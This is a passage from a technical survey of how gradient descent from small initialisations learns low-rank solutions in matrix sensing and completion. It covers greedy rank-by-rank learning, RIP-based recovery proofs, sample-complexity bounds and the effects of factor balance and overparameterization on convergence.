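In the first phase, the last condition concerns only the starting point, which one can choose. In later phases, it depends on the flow's entire earlier path. The condition is plausible in the fully observed example because, near diag(4, 0), the error in the first entry shrinks exponentially while the second entry grows exponentially, so eventually almost all of the deviation lies in the new direction. But the measurements could in principle make the old errors decay too slowly or the component in the new direction start too small. Li and colleagues left justifying the conditions to future work.

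The conditions fail on some of the problems in earlier sections. When the trace is the only measurement, all eigenvalues of 𝒜∗(y) are equal, and the limit has full rank and depends on X_init. In the commuting example with data 1.01 and 1, the first stop, diag(1.01, 0, 0), is a saddle even among rank-one matrices, since adding to the second entry of z lowers the loss. The flow from αI stays diagonal, so it never moves in that direction. The theorem for commuting measurements therefore does not conflict with the greedy description, because commuting measurements have enough symmetry to violate the generic conditions.

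Belabbas had analysed the start of training earlier in 2020. According to Li and colleagues, he tried to show that the flow is approximately rank one very early on, but did not rule out that the approximation error grows later, so his analysis could not determine where training ends. Their own theorem does determine this when rank one is enough to minimise the loss.

### Experiments on the greedy path

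Li and colleagues tested the greedy description on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3, with eigenvalues 17.41, 8.85 and 4.31. They observed each symmetric pair of entries with probability 0.3. The greedy algorithm recovered the matrix in three phases. They also ran gradient descent from random full-rank starts, 20 times at each scale. As the starts shrank, it came closer to the greedy path, and it passed near the same stopping points of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3. These results support the assumption that the generic conditions hold for this problem, which nobody has proved.

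The convergence was slow at depth 2, as the theorem predicts. In these data the two largest eigenvalues of 𝒜∗(y) are 6.23 and 5.41, so the exponent in the bound is about 0.06, and making X₀ 100,000 times smaller only halves the bound. A start along the leading eigenvector does not need this filtering, and its error is proportional to its size. At starting norms from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵, such starts came orders of magnitude closer to the limiting path than random starts of the same norm. Simulating a vanishing start therefore takes less computation with the greedy algorithm than with very small random numbers.

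They also compared the solutions when only a quarter of the entries were observed. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully, while nuclear norm minimisation and rank-one matrix pursuit did not. Gradient descent from a small start did better than those two. Rank-one matrix pursuit chooses its directions by the same rule as greedy low-rank learning but doesn't keep training the old columns, so that training must have made a difference.

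Deeper factorizations do not need as small a start. Let s be the size of X₀ = sI, and suppose that a rank-one matrix fits the data. At depth 2, a heuristic estimate puts the part of the solution outside rank one at order s^(1−μ₂/μ₁). For products of three or more factors, Li and colleagues proved that the flow comes within order s of the rank-one fit, under some further regularity assumptions. With μ₁ = 6.23 and μ₂ = 5.41, and ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would require s ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ at depth 2 but only s ≈ 0.01 at greater depths. The order does not improve beyond depth 3, which fits Arora and colleagues' observation that depths 3 and 4 gave almost the same results.

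Greater depth slows the escape from zero. The escape time is proportional to log(1/s) at depth 2 but grows like s^(−1/3) at depth 3, and Li and colleagues needed adaptive step sizes to simulate the deeper products. In their experiments with rank-3 matrices, starts of about 10⁻³ led to good low-rank solutions at depths above 2. *Efficient Compression of Overparameterized Deep Models through Low-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2023) reports the same sequence for products of three factors started at scale 10⁻³, with the singular values rising one at a time while the rest stayed near their starting values. The pattern appeared under full observation, with random Gaussian measurements, and with 20% of the entries observed.

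### All the phases under RIP

In *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) proved the rank-by-rank description for every phase of gradient descent with finite steps. They assume the restricted isometry property (RIP) instead of making an assumption about how the flow arrives at each phase.

Let X⋆ have rank r⋆ and distinct non-zero eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > …, and let Xₛ be the PSD matrix of rank at most s that fits the measurements best. Their condition number κ∗ is λ₁ divided by the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues, including the gap between the last one and zero. The theorem has three conditions:

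- 𝒜 satisfies RIP at order 2r⋆ + 1 with δ ≤ 10⁻¹²/(κ∗^4.5·r⋆).
- The start is U₀ = αB, where B overlaps with all the leading eigenvectors of X⋆. A Gaussian B does so with high probability.
- The step size is at most 10⁻⁴·δ/λ₁.

Then, for all small enough α, there are times T₁ < T₂ < … at which UUᵀ is within a multiple of α^(1/(Mκ∗²)) of X₁, X₂ and so on, where M is a universal constant. Up to time Tₛ, all but the s largest singular values of U tend to zero as α does. The sequence ends at X⋆ if U has at least r⋆ columns. If U has fewer, gradient descent converges to the best fit possible with that many columns, a case that earlier work on small starts had not covered.

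The proof repeats the same argument for each rank s. It splits U into a part aligned with the s leading eigenvectors of X⋆ and a remainder.

1. At first the iterates behave like power iteration, which makes the aligned part much larger than the remainder.
2. The weakest direction of the aligned part then grows per step by a factor of at least 1 + η(0.5λₛ + 0.5λₛ₊₁), where η is the step size. The remainder grows by at most 1 + η(0.4λₛ + 0.6λₛ₊₁). With eigenvalues 4 and 1 and s = 1, the two factors are 1 + 2.5η and 1 + 2.2η. The remainder is therefore still tiny when the aligned part reaches ordinary size.
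3. The aligned part next approaches Xₛ, but this estimate stops at an error of order κ∗³r⋆δλ₁, which does not shrink with α.
4. To remove the error, Jin and colleagues drop the remainder and compare the iterates with gradient descent on a factor with only s columns. Near Xₛ, that simpler process converges at a linear rate. The two processes stay close for a number of steps that grows without limit as α shrinks, which is long enough for both to come arbitrarily close to Xₛ.

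The last step also shows why the later phases are easier under RIP. RIP ensures that Xₛ is unique and that the loss at rank s is well behaved around it. For general measurements, the greedy algorithm could stop at another local minimiser, and nothing guarantees linear convergence.

The condition on δ is extremely strict. For eigenvalues 4 and 1, κ∗ is 4 and δ must be below about 10⁻¹⁵, so the usual bound for Gaussian operators would require around 10³⁰·n measurements. Even ignoring the numerical constant, the number of measurements grows like nr⋆³, compared with nr⋆² in the theorem of Li, Ma and Zhang. The eigenvalues of X⋆ must also be distinct, because two equal eigenvalues would rise together and the flow would not stop between them.

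The simulations suggest that far weaker conditions are enough. Jin and colleagues used a 50-by-50 matrix of rank 5, a full-size factor and 1,000 to 2,000 Gaussian measurements, with starts between α = 1 and α = 0.001. From small starts, gradient descent moved close to the best rank-one approximation of X⋆, stayed there for a long time, and then did the same at each higher rank, but it did not follow this pattern from α = 1. With more measurements, the iterates passed closer to these approximations, as expected from the δ in the error estimate.

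These runs are good evidence about the order of learning, but weaker evidence about which exact fit gradient descent reaches when there are several. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 unknowns, so the runs with 1,500 and 2,000 measurements have only one exact fit. Li and colleagues' matrix completion experiments, with about 30% of the entries observed, are a better test of whether the rank-by-rank path also determines which solution gradient descent finds.

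## Why a small random start behaves like a spectral method

In the first stage of the proof by Jin and colleagues, the iterates behave like power iteration. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi had introduced that idea to explain why gradient descent from a small random start recovers X⋆ when the factor U has any number of columns r ≥ r⋆, where r⋆ is the true rank.

Most earlier recovery proofs for factored problems took one of two approaches. Some started gradient descent from a spectral initialisation, which is already close to X⋆. Others showed that every local minimum of the loss is global and that every saddle has a direction of descent, then used a modified algorithm to escape the saddles. In practice, people usually run plain gradient descent from a small random initialisation. The results on saddles do not guarantee that this is fast, because plain gradient descent can take exponentially long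 to escape saddles.

Spectral initialisation uses the r⋆ leading eigenvectors of the matrix M = 𝒜∗(y) = 𝒜∗𝒜(X⋆). Under RIP, M is close to X⋆, so these eigenvectors nearly span the column space of X⋆.

### Power iteration in the first steps

With step size η, a gradient step is

Uₜ₊₁ = (I + ηM)Uₜ − η·𝒜∗𝒜(UₜUₜᵀ)Uₜ.

If U has size α, the term with M is of order α and the last term is of order α³. For small α one can drop the cubic term, which gives

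Uₜ ≈ (I + ηM)ᵗU₀.

This is power iteration, the standard way to compute leading eigenvectors by repeated multiplication. The matrix I + ηM has the same eigenvectors as M, and each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 + ηλ. Unlike gradient descent, power iteration usually rescales its result after each step, but rescaling does not change the directions.

Suppose X⋆ has rank one with eigenvalue 1, M has eigenvalue 1 in the same direction, and measurement error gives M eigenvalue 0.1 in every other direction. With η = 0.1, the leading component grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 in 50 steps, and the others grow by 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6. In 100 dimensions, a random column's component in the other 99 directions combined is about ten times as long as its leading component. That ratio falls to about 0.14 after 50 steps and 0.002 after 100.

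The approximation fails once U is no longer small. In the example, suppose the leading component starts at α and we treat 𝒜∗𝒜(UUᵀ) as UUᵀ. With α = 0.001, power iteration predicts a component of 0.1174 after 50 steps, and gradient descent reaches 0.1167. With α = 0.01, power iteration predicts 1.17, but gradient descent reaches only 0.78 because growth slows as the component approaches 1.

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the difference by adding up the dropped terms. Each is of order η‖U‖³, and every later step amplifies it by at most 1 + ηλ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of M. The total is at most of order α³(1 + ηλ₁)³ᵗ/λ₁, while U has size about α(1 + ηλ₁)ᵗ. The relative error is therefore at most proportional to the square of U's current size, so power iteration stays accurate for roughly log(1/α)/(ηλ₁) steps.

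Li, Luo and Lyu studied the same linear stage in the limit as α goes to zero, where a single eigenvector comes to dominate the others. For recovery under RIP, it is enough that the r⋆ leading eigenvectors dominate the remaining n − r⋆. The eigenvalues of M after the r⋆-th come only from measurement error, so RIP ensures a gap between them and the first r⋆. The number of steps the leading eigenvectors take to dominate does not depend on α.

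### Separating signal from noise

The rest of the proof has to distinguish the part of U that will converge to a factor of X⋆ from the part that should stay small. Li, Ma and Zhang had used a moving subspace that depends on all the earlier iterates. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi found a split that depends only on X⋆ and the current U.

Let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of the column space of X⋆. Take an orthonormal basis of the row space of VᵀU as the columns of W, and complete it with the columns of W⊥. Then

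U = UWWᵀ + UW⊥W⊥ᵀ,

where UWWᵀ is the signal and UW⊥W⊥ᵀ is the noise. The matrix W⊥ selects the combinations of columns of U that have no component in the column space of X⋆. The noise is therefore orthogonal to that space and has rank at most r − r⋆, while the signal has rank r⋆.

For example, let X⋆ = e₁e₁ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0), and let U have rows (0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.001). The signal is the column (0.5, 0.05) and the noise is the column (0, 0.001). The 0.05 entry tilts the signal away from e₁, and it would count as error in the rank-one proof by Li, Ma and Zhang. Here it is part of the signal, and the tilt is bounded separately as an angle.

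The proof then tracks the size of the noise, the angle between the column spaces of the signal and X⋆, and the smallest singular value of UW, which measures the signal's strength in its weakest direction.

### The three phases

Scale the problem so that the largest eigenvalue of X⋆ is 1. In this section κ is the condition number of a factor of X⋆, so the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of X⋆ is 1/κ². Li, Ma and Zhang use κ for the ratio of the eigenvalues, which is κ² here. For 2r⋆ ≤ r ≤ n, the phases have these lengths, up to constants:

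| Phase | What changes | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The leading directions of U turn towards those of M | (κ²/η)·log(2κ²√(n/r)) |
| Escape from the saddle | The weakest signal grows from order α to a fixed fraction of its final size | (κ²/η)·log(1/(κα)) |
| Refinement | UUᵀ approaches X⋆ | (κ²/η)·log(max{1, κr⋆/(r − r⋆)}/α) |

The factor κ² appears in every row because the direction with the smallest eigenvalue is always the slowest.

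At the end of the alignment phase, U is still tiny and the test error has barely fallen. But the noise is at most 1/(2κ²) times the weakest signal, and the signal's column space is within an angle of order 1/κ² of the correct one.

More columns shorten this phase. When the Gaussian entries of U₀/α have variance 1/r, the matrix has length about 1 along any fixed direction, but its largest singular value is about √(n/r). The phase takes longer when the ratio of that singular value to that length is larger. For n = 200, the ratio is about 4.5 with r = 10 and about 1 with r = 200.

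The number of columns matters most when r is close to r⋆. The part of U₀ along the r⋆ leading eigenvectors is then a nearly square Gaussian matrix, which can easily be close to singular, leaving one direction almost missing at the start. The probability that its smallest singular value is below a small multiple of ε is about ε^(r−r⋆+1), plus an exponentially small term, so each extra column makes this much less likely.

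**Escape from the saddle.** Zero is a saddle, and matrices U of rank below r⋆ can be saddles too. Let σ be the smallest singular value of VᵀU, which is at most that of the signal. It grows per step by at least a factor of

1 + η/(4κ²) − ησ²

until it reaches 1/(κ√10), at which point the corresponding eigenvalue of UUᵀ is a tenth of its final value. When the eigenvalues of X⋆ are far apart, they rise one at a time, as in the rank-by-rank description, and the escape phase lasts until the smallest has risen.

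The noise can grow too, but its rate is only a small fraction of η/κ². If it starts at order α, it ends the phase at no more than order α^(7/8), which is about 10⁻⁷ for α = 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants.

In the refinement phase, the part of the error that lies in the column space of X⋆ is multiplied by at most 1 − η/(200κ²) at each step, apart from a contribution from the noise. In the simulations, the column space of U moved back away from the leading eigenvectors of M during this phase and towards the column space of X⋆. This happens because the error in the measured gradient depends on UUᵀ − X⋆. That error is large when U is near zero, where it perturbs the eigenvectors of M, and it shrinks as UUᵀ approaches X⋆. Gradient descent can therefore end much closer to X⋆ than the spectral initialisation it resembles at the start.

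*Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) uses the same phases and lemmas for noisy data. It bounds the angle in two parts, one that power iteration controls and one that stays at the scale of the measurement noise.

### The recovery theorem

For 2r⋆ ≤ r ≤ n, the main theorem of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi has three conditions:

- 𝒜 satisfies RIP at order 2r⋆ + 1 with δ ≤ c/(κ⁴√r⋆).
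- The step size is at most c/κ⁴.
- U₀ is α times a Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/r, and α is at most a constant times the smaller of 1/(κ⁷n) and r^(1/4)·κ^(−1/2)·n^(−3/4)·(2κ²√(n/r))^(−6κ²).

Then, with probability at least 1 − C·exp(−c′r), there is an iteration t, at most of order

(κ²/η)·log((nκ/r)·max{1, κr⋆/(r − r⋆)}/α),

at which

‖UₜUₜᵀ − X⋆‖_F ≤ C·n^(21/16)·κ^(81/16)·r⋆^(1/8)·r^(−15/16)·α^(21/16).

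The right-hand side goes to zero as α does, while the number of steps grows only like log(1/α). Squaring a small α roughly doubles the number of steps and squares the factor α^(21/16).

The condition on δ does not depend on r, so using a larger factor does not require more measurements. The condition is chosen to keep M close to X⋆. Under RIP, the eigenvalues of M − X⋆ are at most about δ√r⋆ in absolute value. The condition makes this bound smaller than c/κ⁴, which is c/κ² times the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of X⋆. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far a perturbation can turn eigenvectors. It implies that the leading eigenvectors of M are within an angle of order 1/κ² of the column space of X⋆, as the later phases require.

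For Gaussian measurements, m of order nr⋆²κ⁸ is enough. This bound grows as the fourth power of the eigenvalue ratio κ², while the bound in Li, Ma and Zhang's theorem grows as the sixth power and has extra logarithmic factors. Both bounds include the factor r⋆², and Stöger and Soltanolkotabi left open whether it is necessary.

The exponent 21/16 comes from how the proof balances its estimates. Noise of size α^(7/8) contributes α^(7/4) to UUᵀ. The proof stops the refinement phase a little early so that the noise stays below the remaining error throughout, which multiplies the exponent by ¾ and gives ¾ × 7/4 = 21/16. If the noise did not grow, it would contribute only order α².

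### How small the start has to be

The most restrictive part of the theorem is the power −6κ² in the condition on α. Leaving out the other factors, it gives these limits:

| Ratio of eigenvalues κ² | r = n | r = n/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.00024 |
| 2 | 6·10⁻⁸ | 1.5·10⁻¹¹ |
| 4 | 2·10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁹ |
| 9 | 10⁻⁶⁸ | 10⁻⁸⁴ |

The limits are so small because the proof requires power iteration to stay accurate until the weakest direction of X⋆ has aligned. Alignment takes about κ²·log(2κ²√(n/r))/η steps. During that time, the strongest direction grows by a factor of about (2κ²√(n/r))^(κ²), so the start has to be small enough for that direction to remain small after this growth.

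Part of the exponent comes from loose estimates. The cubic error term grows three times as fast as U on a logarithmic scale, so the argument requires an exponent of about −3κ² in the bound on α². Stöger and Soltanolkotabi lose one factor of 2 in bounding the ratio of growth rates and another in rounding up the number of steps, which gives −12κ² for α², or −6κ² for α. Without those losses, the same argument would give about −1.5κ² for α. For κ² = 4 and r = n, that would allow a start of about 4·10⁻⁶ instead of 2·10⁻²². The required start would still shrink exponentially in κ².

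Very small starts add relatively little running time, since log(1/α) is only about seven times as large for α = 10⁻²² as for α = 10⁻³.

### A factor with exactly r⋆ columns

When r = r⋆, a similar theorem holds with a lower probability of success. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, the failure probability is of order ε plus a term exponentially small in r⋆. The error bound contains (nα/ε)^(21/16), and a smaller ε requires a smaller α. The proof aligns U as before, then adds a column of zeros. Gradient descent never changes this column, so the analysis for r⋆ + 1 columns applies to the later phases.

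Once UUᵀ is close enough to X⋆, known local results show that it converges to X⋆ linearly, with the error shrinking by a fixed factor per step. Together, these results give recovery in polynomial time. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi believe this was the first recovery result for plain gradient descent from a random start that assumes only RIP. An earlier proof by Chen and co-authors, for the rank-one problem of phase retrieval, relied on the independence and rotational symmetry of Gaussian measurements.

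With more than r⋆ columns, gradient descent approaches X⋆ more slowly. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* combines the theorem with a local result by Zhuo and co-authors to show that the squared error is at most of order 1/T² after T steps, which matches the paper's lower bound in its dependence on T. Gradient descent can converge to X⋆ only if it does not settle at another nearby fit of rank at most r, and a larger r makes such settling harder to rule out.

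### An orthonormal start with n columns

The alignment phase is unnecessary for the start that Li, Ma and Zhang used, α times an n-by-n orthonormal matrix, because then U₀W = αV and the signal has the same column space as X⋆ from the beginning. The condition on α becomes α ≤ c/(κ³n), without the exponential factor. For κ² = 4 and n = 100 this is about 0.001, up to the constant, whereas the theorem for a Gaussian start of the same shape requires α below 10⁻²². The two starts are not very different, so the gap suggests that the exponential condition comes at least partly from the method of proof.

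In the detailed version of the 2018 theorem, δ has to shrink with α because the angle accumulates. In the later proof, the bound on the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 − η/(4κ²) per step before the gradient error adds to it. These additions form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the angle stays below a fixed level however long the phase lasts. The noise may also grow by more than a constant factor, from α to α^(7/8), which still vanishes as α does. A fixed δ is therefore enough for every small α.

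### Experiments on columns and start size

For their other simulations, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi used the same kind of problem as in their 400,000-iteration run, with n = 200 and r⋆ = 5. All the non-zero eigenvalues of X⋆ equaled 1. They first varied the number of columns, keeping α at 1/(70n²), about 3.6·10⁻⁷.

In the first iterations, gradient descent and power iteration approached the leading eigenvectors of M at the same rate. U aligned with these eigenvectors in fewer steps when it had more columns. The curves for the weakest signal and the test error had similar shapes for every number of columns r, but were shifted slightly later when r was small. This fits the phase lengths, each of which is a logarithm if we ignore constants. The logarithm for the alignment phase falls from 2.2 at 10 columns to 0.7 at 200, while the one for the escape phase is 14.8 in both cases.

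Alignment kept getting faster as r increased beyond n, although the rank of U₀ can no longer increase there and the theorem predicts no further gain. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi suggest that this happens because U₀ becomes better conditioned. The orthonormal case supports their explanation, since U₀U₀ᵀ approaches α²I as the number of Gaussian columns grows, and a start with U₀U₀ᵀ = α²I needs no alignment.

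They also varied the number of columns from 5 to 30, with α = 10⁻³, and counted the iterations until the squared test error fell below 10⁻⁴, averaging ten runs for each number of columns. Going from 5 columns to 10 reduced the count, but adding more made little difference, so a few extra columns were enough to avoid an unlucky start.

One experiment tested the effect of the start size α, using 180 columns and stopping each run when the loss fell below 0.5·10⁻⁹. As α decreased, the test error fell roughly like a power of α, as the theorem predicts.

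These runs are good evidence for the alignment phase and for the benefit of small starts. But the eigenvalues of X⋆ were all equal, so κ was 1 in every run. The experiments cannot show whether ill-conditioned matrices need close to κ⁸ times as many measurements, or starts as small as the sizes listed in the table above.

### Large starts

Gradient descent from a large start can fit the data without learning the low-rank structure. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes "lazy training", in which a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting point and its parameters hardly move. It shows that a suitable scale factor can make essentially any parametric model train this way if the model's output is close to zero at the start.

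A 2-by-2 example shows the difference between the two regimes. Let every entry of X⋆ be 2, and let X₁₂ = 2 be the only measurement. Under gradient flow from U₀ = αI, the two diagonal entries of X remain equal to a common value a. If b is the off-diagonal entry, a² − b² keeps its initial value α⁴. The flow ends at b = 2 and a = √(4 + α⁴):

| α | Diagonal entries of X at the end | Singular values of U at the end |
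|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.00 and 0.00005 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.06 and 0.49 |
| 10 | 100.02 | 10.1 and 9.9 |

All three endpoints fit the measurement exactly. When α = 0.01, one singular value grows 200-fold and the other shrinks almost to zero, which leaves X close to the rank-one matrix X⋆. When α = 10, both singular values change by only 1%, and the diagonal entries stay near their starting value of 100.

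The flow equation explains why. As long as X stays close to α²I,

dX/dt = −𝒜∗(r)X − X𝒜∗(r) ≈ −2α²𝒜∗(r),

where r is the residual. This is gradient descent on X itself, sped up by a factor of 2α². The extra factor of X that made large directions grow faster than small ones has become almost a constant, and the tendency towards low rank disappears with it.

For general matrix sensing, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi cite Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's (2019) analysis of large starts. If U has at least as many entries as there are measurements and the start is large enough, gradient descent converges to zero loss at a linear rate. But U stays close to U₀, so UUᵀ does not recover X⋆.

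When Stöger and Soltanolkotabi repeated their 400,000-iteration run with α = 0.5 instead of 10⁻³, they again saw the training error fall at a linear rate to machine precision while the test error barely changed.

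## Later guarantees on sample size, rectangular matrices and matrix completion

The recovery theorem of Stöger and Soltanolkotabi covers PSD matrices and measurements that satisfy RIP. With Gaussian measurements, it requires about nr⋆²κ⁴ of them, where κ in this section is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of X⋆ itself. Nuclear norm minimisation needs only about nr⋆. Later papers have relaxed each of the theorem's conditions, though often by giving up the small random start or the extra columns in the factor.

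### Where the square of the rank comes from

As in the first recovery proof, RIP bounds the error in the measured gradient. This error is 𝒜∗𝒜(Z) − Z, where Z = UUᵀ − X⋆, and the bound is about δ√r when Z has rank r and eigenvalues between −1 and 1. For Gaussian measurements, the bound is about √(nr²/m), which is small only when m is well above nr².

Other researchers had conjectured that a more refined estimate might remove the extra factor of r. Stöger and Zhu (2024), in *Non-convex matrix sensing*, proved that no estimate covering all such Z at once can do so. For ranks up to n/16, with high probability, some Z has an error of at least √(nr²/m)/16. Their argument finds a bad Z by looking at the measurement matrices:

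1. Fix a unit vector u and consider only matrices Z with Zu = 0. Then uᵀZu = 0, so the error in direction u is (1/m)·Σ(uᵀAᵢu)·trace(AᵢZ).
2. The numbers uᵀAᵢu are independent of the parts of the Aᵢ that affect trace(AᵢZ). Given these numbers, the weighted sum (1/m)·Σ(uᵀAᵢu)Aᵢ therefore acts on Z like a Gaussian matrix with entries of order 1/√m.
3. Such a matrix has many singular values of order √(n/m). If Z lines up with the r largest, the error is about r√(n/m), which equals √(nr²/m).

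If the matrix Z is chosen before the measurements are drawn, the error is much smaller, about √(nr/m). For n = 1,000, r = 16 and m = 160,000 measurements, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.32 for a matrix chosen in advance and 1.26 for the worst matrix.

The iterates of gradient descent fall between these cases. They depend on the measurements, but the algorithm is not designed to find the worst Z. Stöger and Zhu made this precise with "virtual sequences", extra runs of gradient descent used only in the proof. For each w in a fine grid of unit vectors, they compare the real run with a virtual one that does not depend on the numbers wᵀAᵢw. Ordinary probability bounds apply to the virtual run, and the real run stays close to it.

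They used this argument to prove that order nr⋆κ² Gaussian measurements are enough for gradient descent to converge to X⋆ at a linear rate. If each measurement has noise of standard deviation σ after being divided by √m, the error is of order σκ√(nr⋆), which is within a factor κ of the best any method can achieve.

The theorem assumes a spectral start and a factor with exactly r⋆ columns. The spectral start is already close to X⋆ in spectral norm, but its Frobenius error can be √r⋆ times larger. The difficult part of the proof covers the iterations in which gradient descent brings the Frobenius error down too. An earlier method reached order nr⋆ measurements by avoiding this stage. It ran a few steps of projected gradient descent on the full matrix before switching to the factor.

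Stöger and Zhu's guarantee still requires about κ² times as many samples as nuclear norm minimisation, a factor of 100 when κ = 10. They leave open whether this factor is necessary. Their step size also has to shrink as κ grows, so reaching accuracy ε takes about κ²·log(1/ε) iterations.

Other algorithms have since matched the sample size and removed κ from the iteration count. Li and Huang (2026), in *Scaled Gradient Descent for Ill-Conditioned Low-Rank Matrix Recovery with Optimal Sampling Complexity*, treat rectangular matrices X = UVᵀ. They multiply the gradient for U by (VᵀV)⁻¹ and the gradient for V by (UᵀU)⁻¹, so that strong and weak directions converge at similar speeds. About log(1/ε) iterations are then enough. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Optimal Sample Complexity of Riemannian Gauss-Newton for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, solve a small least-squares problem at each step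 and then cut the result back to rank r⋆. Their error bound after t steps is proportional to 2^(−2ᵗ), a factor of about 2·10⁻¹⁰ after five steps.

Both theorems again assume a spectral start and a known rank, as do all the methods that Wu and colleagues compare, so r⋆² still seems to be the best available factor for a small random start. The smaller error √(nr⋆/m) applies in the alignment phase, because that phase depends on 𝒜∗𝒜(X⋆) and X⋆ does not depend on the measurements. The obstacle is in the later phases, where the iterates do depend on the measurements. A proof with virtual sequences would have to track the iterates as they escape from zero, while a small difference between the real and virtual runs grows along with the signal.

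Some newer guarantees for factors with extra columns depend even more strongly on the rank. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) requires about nr⋆⁵κ¹⁰ Gaussian measurements, up to logarithmic factors, for its own variant of gradient descent. This bound does not depend on the number of columns.

### Balance between two factors

A rectangular matrix needs two factors, X = UVᵀ, and the product does not determine their sizes. Cui and Xu (2026) point out in *Convexity in Disguise* that replacing U by UG and V by V(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the loss unchanged for every invertible matrix G. For a PSD matrix X = UUᵀ, U can change only by a rotation, which does not affect its size.

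The sizes of the factors matter because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor. Suppose the target is the number 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Near a solution, the largest curvature is about u² + v², so the step size has to stay below about 2/(u² + v²). This limit is 1 at u = v = 1 but only 0.0002 at u = 100 and v = 0.01, which fits the target equally well.

Gradient flow cannot correct an imbalance. It follows

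dU/dt = −𝒜∗(r)V and dV/dt = −𝒜∗(r)ᵀU,

where r is the residual, and the product rule gives UᵀU and VᵀV the same derivative. Their difference UᵀU − VᵀV therefore keeps its initial value. From a start of scale α this value is of order α², which is negligible once the factors reach ordinary size, so a small start produces nearly balanced factors without any penalty. Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie (2023) used this kind of coupling between the factors to prove that gradient descent from a small random start recovers rectangular low-rank matrices, even when the factors have extra columns.

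Many earlier proofs added the penalty ‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖_F² to the loss. When the factors have exactly r⋆ columns, this penalty is unnecessary. Cui and Xu prove linear convergence without it for noisy data and a broad class of losses, provided the start is already close to the truth. Their proof uses a different penalty that appears only in the analysis. In the PSD case, let U⋆ be a factor of X⋆ and rotate U to bring it as close to U⋆ as possible. The matrix U⋆ᵀU is then symmetric, so the penalty ‖U⋆ᵀU − UᵀU⋆‖_F² and its gradient are both zero. Adding this penalty therefore changes no step of the algorithm, but it makes the loss strongly convex near U⋆ because it adds curvature in the directions of rotation, where the original loss is flat.

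### Extra columns and slow convergence

With more than r⋆ columns, some directions of the factors have to shrink to zero, and the loss is very flat there. A single entry x = uv with target zero and loss ½x² shows what balance does to the speed. Gradient flow gives

dx/dt = −(u² + v²)x.

If u = v, x falls only like 1/t, as in the PSD case. If u and v differ, u² + v² never falls below the conserved quantity |u² − v²|, so x shrinks exponentially.

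A balancing penalty removes this advantage. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, add ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖_F² to the loss. For the single entry, the total is

½u²v² + ⅛(u² − v²)² = ⅛(u² + v²)².

Under this loss, u² + v² falls like 1/t from any start. The table shows x starting from 1.41·10⁻⁶. The unbalanced start has u = 1.41·10⁻³ and v = 10⁻³.

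| Time | Balanced start | Unbalanced start | Unbalanced start with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3.7·10⁻⁷ | 2.8·10⁻⁷ | 3.5·10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁷ | 4.8·10⁻⁸ | 3.2·10⁻¹¹ | 4.6·10⁻⁸ |
| 3·10⁷ | 1.6·10⁻⁸ | 6.6·10⁻²⁰ | 1.6·10⁻⁸ |

The exponential rate is of order α², so it takes effect only after a time of order 1/α². Making the start ten times smaller makes the final convergence a hundred times slower, although the error is also smaller when this stage begins.

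*How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023), which proves the lower bound for the PSD case discussed earlier, also shows that gradient descent converges linearly for general matrices with two separate factors, at a rate that depends on the size of the initialization. Symmetry is therefore part of the reason for the slow convergence in the PSD case, because the two factors in X = UUᵀ are equal and there is no imbalance between them to speed it up.

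Chen and colleagues prove a matching slow rate for the penalised loss. Let the factors have k columns, and let σ₁ and σᵣ be the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of X⋆. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The start is within a small multiple of σᵣ of a balanced factorisation of X⋆.
- The step size η is at most a small multiple of 1/σ₁.
- The number of measurements is at least of order κ²(n₁ + n₂)k² for an n₁-by-n₂ matrix, or more if the noise is strong.

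After t steps, the largest singular value of the error is at most of order 1/(ηt + 1/σᵣ), until it reaches the level set by the noise. In a constructed example with infinitely many measurements, the error does fall like 1/t. If k = r⋆, the rate is linear.

The proof stacks U on top of V and rewrites the penalised loss as the distance between the stacked matrix times its transpose and a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues of both signs. The product is PSD, so it can match only the positive eigenvalues. Its part along the negative eigenvalues shrinks at a linear rate. Its part along the zero eigenvalues shrinks at a relative rate that depends only on its own size and falls as it gets smaller, which causes the 1/t rate.

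The k² term makes this theorem less useful for factors with many columns. For a 200-by-200 matrix and k = 10, (n₁ + n₂)k² is 40,000, already the number of entries in the matrix. By contrast, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's condition on the measurements does not depend on the number of columns.

Changing the algorithm can restore a linear rate. *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization* (2025) attributes the slowdown to the loss of local convexity when the factor has extra columns. Its method multiplies the gradient by (UᵀU + λI)⁻¹, a scaling related to Li and Huang's, where λ keeps the inverse bounded. In the one-entry PSD example, this changes du/dt = −u³ to du/dt = −u³/(u² + λ). The new right-hand side is close to −u while λ is much smaller than u², so u shrinks exponentially during that time.

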